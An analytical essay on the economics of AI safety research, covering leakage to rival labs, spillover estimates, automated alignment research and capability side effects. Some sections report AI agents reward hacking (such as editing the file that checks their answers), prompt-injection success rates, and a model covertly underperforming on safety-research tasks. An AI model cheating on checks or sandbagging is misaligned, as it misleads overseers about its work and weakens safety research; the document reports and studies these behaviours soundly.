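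A shared hazard gives labs another reason to publish. Suppose a disaster at any lab would cost each lab 100. If a lab publishes a method that lowers the chance of disaster at its rivals by 3 percentage points in total, its own expected loss falls by 3. If the rivals' better products cost it 2 in lost business, publishing leaves it 1 better off. The models of leakage omit this gain, because in them a rival's improvement can only hurt the lab that published.

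These motives give a lab little reason to publish its training data or a frank account of its accidents. Labs have more reason to publish research that is new enough to impress other scientists and that they can share without losing many customers. So the research in which labs compete hardest for customers leaks least to rivals, and an average leakage rate for all safety research would hide this.

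### Why rivals need their own researchers

A competitor's paper makes a lab's models safer only after somebody at the lab reads it, works out whether the method suits those models, and makes it work. In the formulas, leakage happens automatically, without these steps.

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms do research partly so that they can learn from others. If so, leakage discourages a firm's research by helping its rivals, but also encourages it by giving the firm more to learn from, which makes its own researchers more valuable. Leakage may even increase the total amount of research in an industry.

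Suppose four rivals each publish findings that would be worth 10 to a lab that could use them fully, for a total of 40. With five safety researchers, the lab can use 20 percent of these findings and gains 8. With ten, it can use 40 percent and gains 16. The five additional researchers are therefore worth 8 to the lab, apart from anything they discover themselves. If the rivals published nothing, the lab would not get this gain.

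In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal found that American companies in two groups of industries tended to do more research where more of it leaked to rivals. They concluded that the wish to learn from rivals may sometimes outweigh the loss from helping them, but warned that this was not a direct test of their theory.

The argument probably applies to safety research, because many methods have to be adapted to a particular model. It weakens the claim that leakage leads labs to cut their safety budgets. But a lab that hires researchers to learn from others still ignores the benefit others get from its own research, so it may do more research than the formulas predict and still do too little.

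The leakage rate also depends partly on the rival. A published interpretability method may be very useful to a lab with a large interpretability team and almost useless to a lab without one.

### Why some models cheat far more than others

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its tracker, which includes a test of how often AI agents exploit a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate across 25 scenarios, at 0.8 percent. The rate was 4.1 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

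Gray Swan sells its services to some of the labs it ranks, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* mentions. The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Even if the ranking were slightly wrong, the gap between the best and worst models would still be very large.

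If safety research leaked completely and labs could use it at no cost, the gaps would probably be much smaller. Secrecy is one possible explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic may know how to prevent cheating but not have told the others. Their models took the top seven places, as one would expect if each company had a method that worked on all its new models.

However, any lab could have found out from published work that its models cheated and why that was worrying. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, published a test for cheating on programming tasks a year before the tracker appeared. The test gives an agent easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the file that checks its answers, and they found that a language model was very good at spotting clear cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that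 it had found cheating in every one of its tests of what models can do. According to IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, Anthropic published research in August 2026 on how a model that learns to cheat in training can go on to behave worse in other ways.

The gaps may therefore reflect differences in effort. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat in training, when they are rewarded for passing a check without doing the task. A lab can close such loopholes, but it probably has to search its own training tasks for them, and reading a competitor's paper can't replace that search. A lab that is short of time, or whose customers don't complain, may decide to leave many open.

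Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, but Google's models did best on a test of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and against Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 percent, compared with 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google evidently has capable safety researchers, so its poor result on cheating may reflect its priorities. But the results would be just as mixed if each lab had made a different discovery and kept it to itself.

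The tracker can't separate these explanations, since it measures how models behave, not what their developers know. If secrecy is the main cause, leakage is low for now, though not necessarily below 1/12. For a remedy that is useful for two years, leakage reaches 1/12 if rivals get the full benefit for the last two months. If effort is the main cause, rivals could already have had much of the benefit but chose not to do the work of using the research.

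## Whether safety research helps later safety work or speeds up capabilities

Rivals who copy a safety method can use it straight away. Other people may build on it for years, and some of them will use it to make AI systems more capable. Labs probably do too little safety research if most of the later benefit goes to safety work, but they may do too much if the research mainly brings dangerous systems closer, even when it works as intended.

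### Why later researchers don't pay

A lab that finds out why a monitoring method fails may save another team a year of work five years later, but it can't charge that team for the finding. Nobody knows yet which team or project will need it. Patents are little help, for the reasons Arrow gave.

In Jones and Williams's knowledge equation, the exponent $\phi$ measures how much earlier knowledge helps later research. Suppose the world's safety researchers will produce findings worth 200 a year for five years, and one project adds 10 percent to the knowledge they start from. With $\phi$ at 0.5, their output rises by about 4.9 percent, which is worth roughly 49 over the five years. A lab that employs a fifth of these researchers gets about 10 of that. If the project costs 30 and earns nothing else, the lab turns it down, even though society would gain 19 after costs. Keeping the finding secret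 wouldn't help, since the lab would still gain only 10 and everyone else would lose the other 39.

The sign of $\phi$ determines whether the project raises or lowers everyone's later output. If $\phi$ is −0.5, the project would use up easy discoveries and lower that output by about 4.7 percent. Nobody seems to have estimated $\phi$ for safety research.

### What cancer trials show about distant pay-offs

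Some of the best evidence that companies neglect slow research comes from medicine. A company that wants to sell a cancer drug usually has to show that patients live longer. It can find out quickly if most patients die within a year or two, but has to wait if most live for a decade. A private company paid for a 3-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for prostate cancer that had not spread.

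In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) examined whether cancers that require longer trials get fewer of them, using trials from 1973 to 2011. They divided patients into 201 groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread, and took a higher five-year survival rate as a sign that trials would take longer. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant organs, which about 10 percent of patients survive for five years, and just over 6,000 for localised cancers, which about 70 percent survive. Only 523 trials tested ways to prevent cancer. Across the groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 8.7 percent fewer trials.

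Early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities. To test this, the researchers looked at leukaemias and other blood cancers, for which regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as blood counts that shows whether a drug works before anyone knows how long patients will live. Blood cancers with longer survival did not have fewer trials. When patients die quickly, a surrogate saves little time, and there blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. This makes it less likely that blood cancers are just easier to study.

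Society also prefers quick results, so that still doesn't show that companies make a mistake. Budish and colleagues therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. When the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials, and the number of privately funded trials was a further 4.4 percent lower. Of the roughly 120 trials longer than 20 years with a known funder, essentially all were publicly funded. The funder is unknown for about half of all trials, but the researchers saw no reason for these gaps to depend on survival.

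They estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life, worth \$89 billion, because trials were slow. Only part of this loss occurs because companies are less willing to wait than society would be. Even a planner who cared only about patients would run more trials if the results came sooner.

The companies may be reluctant because their managers are too impatient or because long trials use up years of patent protection, and the data can't separate these explanations. Patents last 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials begin. If a drug's value falls by 10 percent for each year of waiting, the study's formula implies that a patent protects 83 percent of the drug's value after launch when the trial takes 3 years, and 19 percent when it takes 18.

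Labs depend less on patents, but secrecy can also run out. If an idea needs five years of work before it improves a product, rivals may learn of it before it earns anything. AI companies also seem likely to be impatient, since Anthropic earned most of one quarter's revenue from models less than six months old. But the study leaves out business stealing, so it can't show whether companies do too much quick research. Also, a cancer drug that works today will probably still work in twenty years, but that isn't true of every safety method.

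### How long safety knowledge lasts

A filter trained on this year's attacks may miss next year's. A method that relies on people checking an AI's answers may fail once the answers are too hard for them to check. In Gan's model, by contrast, the stock of safety knowledge never goes out of date.

Take a method that costs 20 to develop and prevents harm worth 5 in every year that it works. Labs release a new generation of models each year, and the method may stop working on any of them. The generation that arrives after four years is much more dangerous, and if the method still works on it, it will prevent expected harm worth 50. The value of the project then depends mostly on how likely the method is to survive each new generation:

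| Chance of surviving each generation | Harm prevented in the first four years | Harm prevented in the dangerous generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.4 | 3.1 | 12.5 |
| 70% | 12.7 | 12.0 | 24.7 |
| 90% | 17.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 |

The project is worth less than its cost at 50 percent and two and a half times its cost at 90 percent. If the method arrives only after the dangerous generation has caused its damage, it prevents none of the 50, no matter how long it would have lasted.

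A short-lived safety method provides most of its value while it is new, when a lab can sell it. A long-lived method does more for later users who pay nothing, so labs have more reason to neglect it. It is hard to predict which methods will last. Training on human ratings has lasted since 2017, which few people would have predicted. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists whether a technique will keep working on smarter models among the problems that are hard to turn into a measurable task. A method that fails may still leave something useful, such as a test or an explanation of why it failed.

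### When AI agents do the research

Safety knowledge can also lose value because it becomes easy to rediscover. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier work, wrote a short paper proposing a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. A method didn't count if it significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

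The best methods closed from 26 percent (for flattery) to 96 percent (for reward hacking) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is modest evidence that the methods last, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement survives extensive further training on other tasks.

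They also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. An agent cost about \$4 an hour in model use, compared with \$150 for a researcher.

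In an earlier project, agents worked on a problem closer to the long-term worry. They had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that after 800 hours of work, the agents had closed 97 percent of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, for about \$18,000. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a field with far more promising ideas than people to work on them.

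Cheaper AI agents would make today's findings worth less to later researchers, because a finding saves them only the cost of discovering it themselves. If that would cost them 100, the finding saves them 100. An agent that took the same number of hours but cost \$4 an hour instead of \$150 could make the discovery for about 3, so the finding would save only that much. A lab that expects such agents soon has a good reason to delay some research, and so does society, provided the danger doesn't arrive first. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that a great deal of safety work might have to happen very fast, and that human researchers are slow and scarce.

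The agents could do this only because people had already built the benchmarks. They would have no score to improve for a failure nobody has learned to measure, and when they trained against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. A good benchmark gives safety researchers an answer before the outcome they care about, as blood counts did in leukaemia trials. Cheap agents therefore make new benchmarks more valuable and the methods that do well on existing ones less valuable. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

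### Who decides what is worth studying

If agents can run hundreds of projects cheaply, somebody still has to choose which ones to run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can do this. Ten safety researchers scored proposals that a model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher clearly preferred one. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and nearly all the others did about as well as chance.

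Skill at other tasks did not seem to help much. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The test is small, and it measures agreement with experts rather than whether a project would have succeeded. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion, and the researchers had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussion. Some of the models' errors also look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On pairs that came from different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the experts 69 percent of the time.

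*IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of research in general, compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers in four fields published the following year. The models found the topics that researchers went on to study but rarely the concrete approaches they took. When experts judged proposals without knowing which came from AI, the AI proposals compared worst with the others on their chance of success. Chen and colleagues' agents did well once people had chosen the problem and a way to measure success, so models may be much better at that kind of work than at finding an approach to an open question.

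Bad judgement could also make automated research dangerous. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such research might convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Agents may also put less effort into safety research than into capability research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16 percent when matched tasks were presented as capability research. If that gap held for real projects, safety research would need about 60 percent more agent time for the same output. OpenAI did not see the gap in an earlier model, so it may not last.

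I don't think any of this means today's safety research is wasted. But in two years, another method for addressing a failure that already has a good benchmark seems likely to be worth less than a way to measure a failure that has none.

### The dispute over training on human feedback

Later researchers can use safety findings to improve capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes some safety techniques as having "capability externalities" because they also make models perform better. Its example is training on human feedback, which safety researchers have argued about for years.

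Reinforcement learning from human feedback was developed to help control AI systems, because it is hard to write down exactly what they should do. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people choose between pairs of video clips. OpenAI began applying the idea to language models in 2019. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, trained with a similar method, came out later that year and set off a rush of investment.

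Critics concluded that safety researchers had helped to start the race they were worried about. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that RLHF had mattered less to commercial progress than people thought, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He argued that as RLHF became more important, it also became more certain that somebody would develop it. He added that holding it back might only have hidden how capable the models already were, and that progress would have been more abrupt when people found out.

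The claim that someone else would have developed the method anyway weakens both sides' arguments. If companies would have developed it a year later to sell better chatbots, the safety researchers sped up capabilities by a year at most, but they also deserve credit for only a year of its safety benefits. Their work during that year then matters more than the method itself, and people disagree about that too.

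The disagreement is partly about what "capability" means. If it means the range of things a system can do, training on human ratings may add fairly little, since much of the ability is already in the model. But almost any method that makes AI do what people intend will increase capability in the sense of what people can get done with the system, because companies won't use a model for much if they can't rely on it.

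### Safety scores that rise with general ability

In a broader test in 2024, *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a single score for general ability, based on its results across many tests, and compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. More capable models did better on several popular benchmarks, including one on common misconceptions and one on moral judgement. On others, such as tests of social bias, the correlation was weak or negative, and more capable models knew more that could help someone build a weapon. The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean passing off an improvement in general ability as progress on safety.

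If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, labs will improve it anyway, and research aimed at it may add little. Such research may even be capability research labeled as safety. But comparing different models can't show what a particular safety method does. Larger models might score higher on both safety and capability tests because of their size, while a method that makes a given model more truthful might not make it any better at mathematics.

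Newer work suggests that "safety" is too broad a category for this question. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A lab can improve one of these without the others, and each improvement could affect capabilities differently.

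Experiments like Chen and colleagues' are more informative about side effects because they compare the same model before and after training. However, Chen and colleagues tested general ability in order to reject methods that damaged it. A method that made the model more capable would have passed, so the test can't rule out a capability side effect.

### Do safer methods make labs bolder?

Safety research may lead a lab to take more risk even when the research adds nothing to a model's abilities. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, which put pedestrians in more danger. Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. In Gan's model, the labs' response to more productive safety research cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

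Safety research can leave society worse off if it leads a lab to release a system it would otherwise have held back. For example, a lab might release a system only if the chance of disaster is below 5 percent. A disaster would cause society a loss of 1,000, and the system is worth 25 to society apart from that risk. At first the risk is 8 percent, so the lab holds the system back. Safety research then halves the risk to 4 percent, and the lab releases it. Society gains 25 but takes on an expected loss of 40, which leaves it 15 worse off than if the lab had held the system back.

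But the lab might have released the system even without the research. In that case, the research lowers society's expected loss from 80 to 40. With these numbers, and before counting its cost, the research is worth having if the chance that the lab would have released the system anyway is above 27 percent. People who think competition forces labs to release dangerous systems should put that chance quite high, which makes it hard for them to also argue that safety research is what lets labs release those systems.

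The argument is stronger for research that removes frequent, visible failures but leaves rare catastrophic ones. A household robot that regularly injured people would not sell. Once researchers fix that problem, customers and managers may trust the robot with much more, even though the rarer danger remains. Fixing the frequent failures can also remove a warning that the lab would otherwise have had.

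Other safety research makes labs more cautious. An evaluation that finds a dangerous ability gives a lab a reason to delay and gives outsiders a reason to demand a delay. Fudenberg and Koh's model also points in the opposite direction to Gan's, because faster safety progress makes it easier for two rivals to slow down together. The effect of safety research on risk-taking therefore seems to depend on both what a lab learns from it about its systems and how much danger it removes.

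### When the side effect reverses the case for a subsidy

Suppose a project costs 20 and would earn a lab 12, none of it taken from rivals. Later safety researchers would gain another 30. The lab turns the project down because it would lose 8, even though the total benefit to society, 42, exceeds the cost. A public subsidy of slightly more than 8 would make the project profitable for the lab, and it seems justified.

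If the method also helped labs build a dangerous system sooner, raising expected harm by 25, society's gain would fall to 17. That is less than the project costs, so the subsidy would pay for something that leaves society worse off on balance, even though the benefit to later researchers is unchanged and still exceeds the project's whole cost. A government that wanted to correct the lab's decision should pay the lab for the project's net effect on others, which is 30 − 25 = 5. With that payment the lab would have 17 and would still, rightly, turn the project down.

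The project breaks even if its side effect adds 22 to expected harm. If each month by which the dangerous system arrives earlier adds 50, that is a speed-up of 0.44 months, or about 13 days. Nobody can forecast a research project's effect on AI progress to within two weeks. Bucknall and colleagues say that such side effects could be a reason not to pursue some research at all, depending on the project and how much risk its funders will accept.

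Training on human feedback suggests that a project's benefits to later safety researchers and its side effects can grow together. Labs adopted the method widely because it was easy to build on, which also made it useful for products. Publishing such a method more widely increases both the benefit and the harm. A test for dangerous abilities probably has a smaller side effect, since it shows what a model can do without showing how to make it do more. If the test's side effect were only 5, society would gain 37 from a project that cost 20, and the case for the subsidy would hold.

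## What data on other industries say about the direction of the error

The examples so far have used invented numbers for how much business a company's research takes from its rivals and how much the rivals gain by learning from it. Economists have tried to measure both effects in ordinary industries, which is difficult because they push rivals' profits in opposite directions. If a computer maker doubles its research and a competitor's profits don't change, the research may not have affected the competitor, or the competitor may have learned enough from it to make up for the business it lost.

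### Separating what rivals learn from what they lose

*Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2010) uses the fact that companies with similar technology don't always compete for the same customers. IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel worked on similar technology. IBM competed with Apple in personal computers, and Intel competed with Motorola in semiconductors, but the two pairs competed little with each other. IBM could therefore learn from Intel's research without losing customers to Intel.

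To measure how close two firms were in technology, the researchers looked at how each firm's patents were spread over 426 technical fields. If $T_{ik}$ is the share of firm $i$'s patents in field $k$, its closeness to firm $j$ is

$$\frac{\sum_k T_{ik}T_{jk}}{\sqrt{\sum_k T_{ik}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k T_{jk}^2}}$$

Two firms' closeness in technology is 0 if they have no patent fields in common and 1 if they have the same share of their patents in each field. If one firm has all its patents in one field and another has half in that field and half in a second, their closeness is 0.71. The researchers measured closeness in product markets the same way, using each firm's sales in different industries.

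For every firm, they then added up the research of all the other firms twice, weighting it first by closeness in technology and then by closeness in product markets. They did this for 715 listed American companies with data from 1980 to 2001, and examined what happened to a firm when either total rose. These are the predictions and the approximate results for a 10 percent rise:

| Effect on a firm's | More research by firms with similar technology | More research by firms in the same markets |
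|---|---|---|
| Market value | Predicted: up. Found: up 2.4% | Predicted: down. Found: down 0.7% |
| Patents, weighted by citations | Predicted: up. Found: up 4.2% | Predicted: none. Found: no clear effect |
| Productivity | Predicted: up. Found: up 1.0% | Predicted: none. Found: no clear effect |
| Own research, relative to sales | Predicted: either. Found: no clear effect | Predicted: either. Found: up 0.8% |

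A competitor's research lowers a firm's market value because investors expect the firm to lose customers or cut its prices. It doesn't make the firm's own engineers less inventive, so market value is the only one of these measures that can show business stealing.

These results come from following the same firms over time. When the researchers compared different firms, both effects on market value had the wrong sign. One possible reason is that fast-growing markets attract competitors who do a lot of research, and firms in those markets are also worth more.

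Following firms over time doesn't remove every such problem. If a scientific breakthrough makes batteries easier to improve, all battery makers will do more research and become more productive, even if none of them learns from the others. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in research that were caused by taxes rather than by scientific opportunities. American states taxed research differently, and the federal tax credit depended partly on how much research a firm had done in the past. If a tax change makes research cheaper for Intel, researchers can check whether IBM becomes more valuable as a result.

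When the analysis used only the research that tax changes could explain, a firm's market value still rose with the research of its technological neighbours and fell with that of its competitors. But the firm's own research no longer clearly rose when its competitors did more, so the original link between the two may have reflected opportunities they shared.

### The private and social returns

To compare the effects, Bloom and colleagues calculated how much another dollar of accumulated research adds to output each year. If all firms are alike, the returns are

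$$\text{social} = \frac{Y}{G}(a+b) \qquad\qquad \text{private} = \frac{Y}{G}\left(a+\frac{c}{2}\right)$$

Here $Y/G$ is a firm's sales divided by its accumulated research, a ratio of 2.48 for the median firm. A 1 percent increase in a firm's own research raises its output by $a$ percent, and the same increase in its technological neighbours' research raises its output by $b$ percent. The same increase in competitors' research lowers the firm's market value by $c$ percent. The researchers assumed that half of this loss comes from business moving to competitors and half from lower prices, which competitors don't gain from.

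They estimated $a$ at 0.045, $b$ at 0.111 and $c$ at 0.072. The social return is 2.48 × 0.156, or about 39 percent a year, and the private return is 2.48 × 0.081, or about 20 percent. Firms would do too much research only if $b$ were less than half of $c$, and it was about three times that. They concluded that the best amount of research was about twice the actual amount. When they relied on tax changes, both returns were lower (27 and 16 percent), but the social return was still well above the private one.

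One study calculated the returns to research in three industries. The social return was about 105 percent in both computer hardware and telecommunications equipment, compared with private returns of 78 and 54 percent. In pharmaceuticals the two returns were nearly equal, at 109 and 107 percent. More than 80 percent of what a drug company gained from its research came from taking business from competitors. For example, a company may profit from a slightly modified version of a competitor's drug without helping patients much.

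Pharmaceuticals may be the best comparison for labs that sell similar models to the same customers. But the estimate of business stealing among drug companies comes from only 334 observations, and it lost statistical significance when the researchers estimated it from tax changes. They also measured the social return in output, which may leave out much of the value of better health. A similar calculation for safety research would leave out much of the harm it prevents.

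In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. They estimated a social return of 57.7 percent and a private return of 13.6 percent, compared with 55.0 and 20.7 percent in the final 2013 version of the original study. The 2010 draft of that study had a much lower social return, 39 percent, so the size of the gap between social and private returns depends a good deal on the method of calculation.

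The private return of 13.6 percent is also hard to take literally. Bloom and colleagues assumed that research loses 15 percent of its value every year, which would mean that firms were losing money on their last dollar of research, even counting the business they took from rivals.

The newer study gives another reason to be cautious about market values. When Lucking and colleagues relied on tax changes for their estimates, the effect of technological neighbours' research on market value fell by about two thirds, although its effect on productivity persisted. A promising technology may make investors keen on every firm that uses it, which can look like firms learning from each other. From 1995 to 2004, a period that includes the dot-com boom, the apparent benefit from neighbours' research was 48 percent larger than in the late 1980s, and the apparent loss to competitors was 38 percent smaller.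 The researchers attributed both differences to investors' enthusiasm for firms that did a lot of research.

### Estimates for the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues' method covers listed firms and misses benefits that reach other people much later. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, Jones and Williams (1998) used existing estimates of the social return and a model of economic growth to work out how much research would be best. In their formula, most of the return is inversely proportional to the amount of research the economy does. If research returns 28 percent and ordinary capital returns 7 percent, the economy should do roughly four times as much research, which would make the two returns about equal. They concluded that the best amount was at least two to four times the actual amount.

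That conclusion is only as good as the estimates behind it, so Jones and Williams checked it with the model in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, which does not start from an estimated gap. They chose its numbers to match growth rates, profit margins and how long inventions stay useful. The exponent $\lambda$, which reflects duplication, was harder to determine, so they tried several values. With an interest rate of 7 percent after inflation, one typical version gave these results:

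| Value of $\lambda$ | Best amount of research divided by what firms choose |
|---|---|
| 0.25 (heavy duplication) | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 2.17 |
| 1.00 (no duplication) | 2.55 |

They also removed the causes of error one at a time. If inventors could collect the whole value of their inventions to buyers, they would do 140 percent more research. If the only change were that inventors collected the gains when later researchers built on their work, they would do 16 to 36 percent more. If they ignored the profits they took from the makers of older products, they would do 24 percent less. If they took account of duplication, they would do half as much, assuming $\lambda$ were 0.5.

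In this model, firms do too much research only if duplication is very heavy and interest rates are high, since high rates make benefits to later researchers worth less today. Jones and Williams judged from evidence on productivity that $\lambda$ was at least about 0.5. At that value and an interest rate of 7 percent, firms did too little research even if only a tenth of new designs were really new and the rest replaced existing products.

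AI safety research could come closer to these conditions than ordinary research does. Labs that keep findings secret duplicate more of each other's work. Findings that soon go out of date provide few later benefits, which has much the same effect as high interest rates. But in the model, the strongest reason for too little research is value that inventors can't collect. Safety research probably creates more of this value than ordinary research does, because the outsiders it protects from harm don't pay for that protection.

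A later estimate by Jones and Summers doesn't require measuring each effect separately. They assume that growth in income per person comes from research. The United States spends about 2.7 percent of its income on research each year, and income per person grows by about 1.8 percent. If that gain is permanent and the discount rate is 5 percent a year, a year's research is worth 36 percent of a year's income, or about 13 times its cost. This estimate already includes lost business and duplication, because growth is what remains after firms' gains and losses cancel out.

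Jones and Summers considered reasons this estimate might be too high, such as growth from other investment or from practice, and still found large returns. But their figure is an average. If the first half of a research budget returns 20 times its cost and the second half returns nothing, the average is 10, but there is no reason to spend more.

### How the same test would work for AI safety

One could measure how close two labs are in safety research by comparing the topics of their safety papers, and how close they are in product markets by comparing their customers. One could then see how one lab's safety research affects the others.

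Patents are a poor measure of safety research. A fixed set of tests could instead measure how often each lab's models cheat, obey hidden instructions or help with attacks. If labs learn from each other, a lab's failure rate should fall when labs that work on the same safety problems do more research. A competitor's research should affect a lab's failure rate only if the lab learns from it or responds to it, but it should lower the lab's market value if it draws customers away.

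AI labs are too similar for this method to work well. The 715 companies in the original study form about 255,000 pairs, and many of those pairs were close in technology but not in product markets, or the reverse. Five labs form only ten pairs, and most of those pairs are close in both. If one lab did more safety research, it would be almost impossible to tell how much another lab gained by learning from that research and how much it lost to stronger competition.

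The test also requires a measure of how much safety research each lab does, which companies don't normally report separately. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), for example, gives the company's total computing costs but no figure for safety. One could count safety staff instead. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, mostly from the teams that build its models.

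Even a good count would mix safety with capabilities. Suppose a rival's market value rises by 3 percent after it copies a training method that makes models both safer and more useful. If investors care only about the usefulness, the test would wrongly attribute the gain to safety research.

A research tax credit wouldn't solve this, because it usually also makes capability research cheaper. Anthropic's staff moves wouldn't either, because the company may have made them in response to models becoming more dangerous, which would also give its rivals a reason to do more safety research. A law that required only some labs to do more safety research might offer a better opportunity, if those labs were chosen for reasons that had little to do with their products.

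### What Anthropic's share price adds

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, so there is now a share price for a company whose main business is frontier AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft already had share prices, but these depend heavily on their other businesses. The Business Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* reports that SpaceX, which also develops AI, went public in June and that OpenAI might do so in 2027.

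Economists could use Anthropic's share price for an event study, which compares a share price after an announcement with what it would probably have been without one. If technology shares rise by 1 percent and Anthropic's shares usually move twice as much, economists would expect Anthropic's shares to rise by 2 percent. If they rise by 5 percent instead, economists would attribute the extra 3 percentage points to the announcement. Studying many days on which rivals published safety findings might show whether investors expected Anthropic to gain or lose from them.

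Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on 30 November, after the company said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Investors may have been rewarding caution, or they may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was very powerful. They may also have been reacting to rumours the weekend before, which Nolan describes, that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. The rise can't be used to test for business stealing, because that requires seeing how a company's shares respond to news about a rival's safety work, and this news was about Anthropic's own.

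Anthropic's share price also moves a lot for other reasons. On the first day of trading, it closed 13 percent below its opening price. If it normally moves about 5 percent a day, an announcement would have to move it about 10 percent to stand out clearly, or \$120 billion at the early market value of \$1.2 trillion. With 100 separate announcements, one could detect an average effect of about 1 percent, or \$12 billion, but few safety papers are likely to be worth that much to a competitor.

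A larger problem is that a rival's safety research can raise Anthropic's value even if Anthropic learns nothing from it. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident at any frontier lab could lead to a public backlash and strict regulation that would hurt its business. If a rival's safeguard costs Anthropic 2 percent of its value in lost customers but adds 1.5 percent by making such an incident less likely, the share price falls by only 0.5 percent. An economist using the original method would then estimate business stealing at a quarter of its true size.

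A share price doesn't reflect how much harm the public avoids unless the company expects to pay for that harm. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Investors have no reason to pay more for protection against a disaster that would make money worthless.

### Citations as a substitute

Citation data might avoid some of these problems. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) studied 800,000 papers that companies published between 1980 and 2015 and the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. According to the American Economic Association, rivals' patents were as likely as a company's own to cite its research in 1990, but twice as likely by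 2015.

This result differs from Cohen and Levinthal's finding that leakage is sometimes associated with more research. Perhaps this is because Arora and colleagues looked at rivals' use of a company's own papers, where it is easier to see how helping competitors hurts the company.

For AI safety, one could count how often a lab's safety papers are cited in its own model reports and in rivals' reports. If labs published less on the topics that rivals used most, leakage would be a likely reason. Five labs, ten topics and five years would give 250 observations, compared with only ten pairs of labs. But a lab that published less might be keeping its findings secret rather than doing less research, and its rivals might use a method without citing it.

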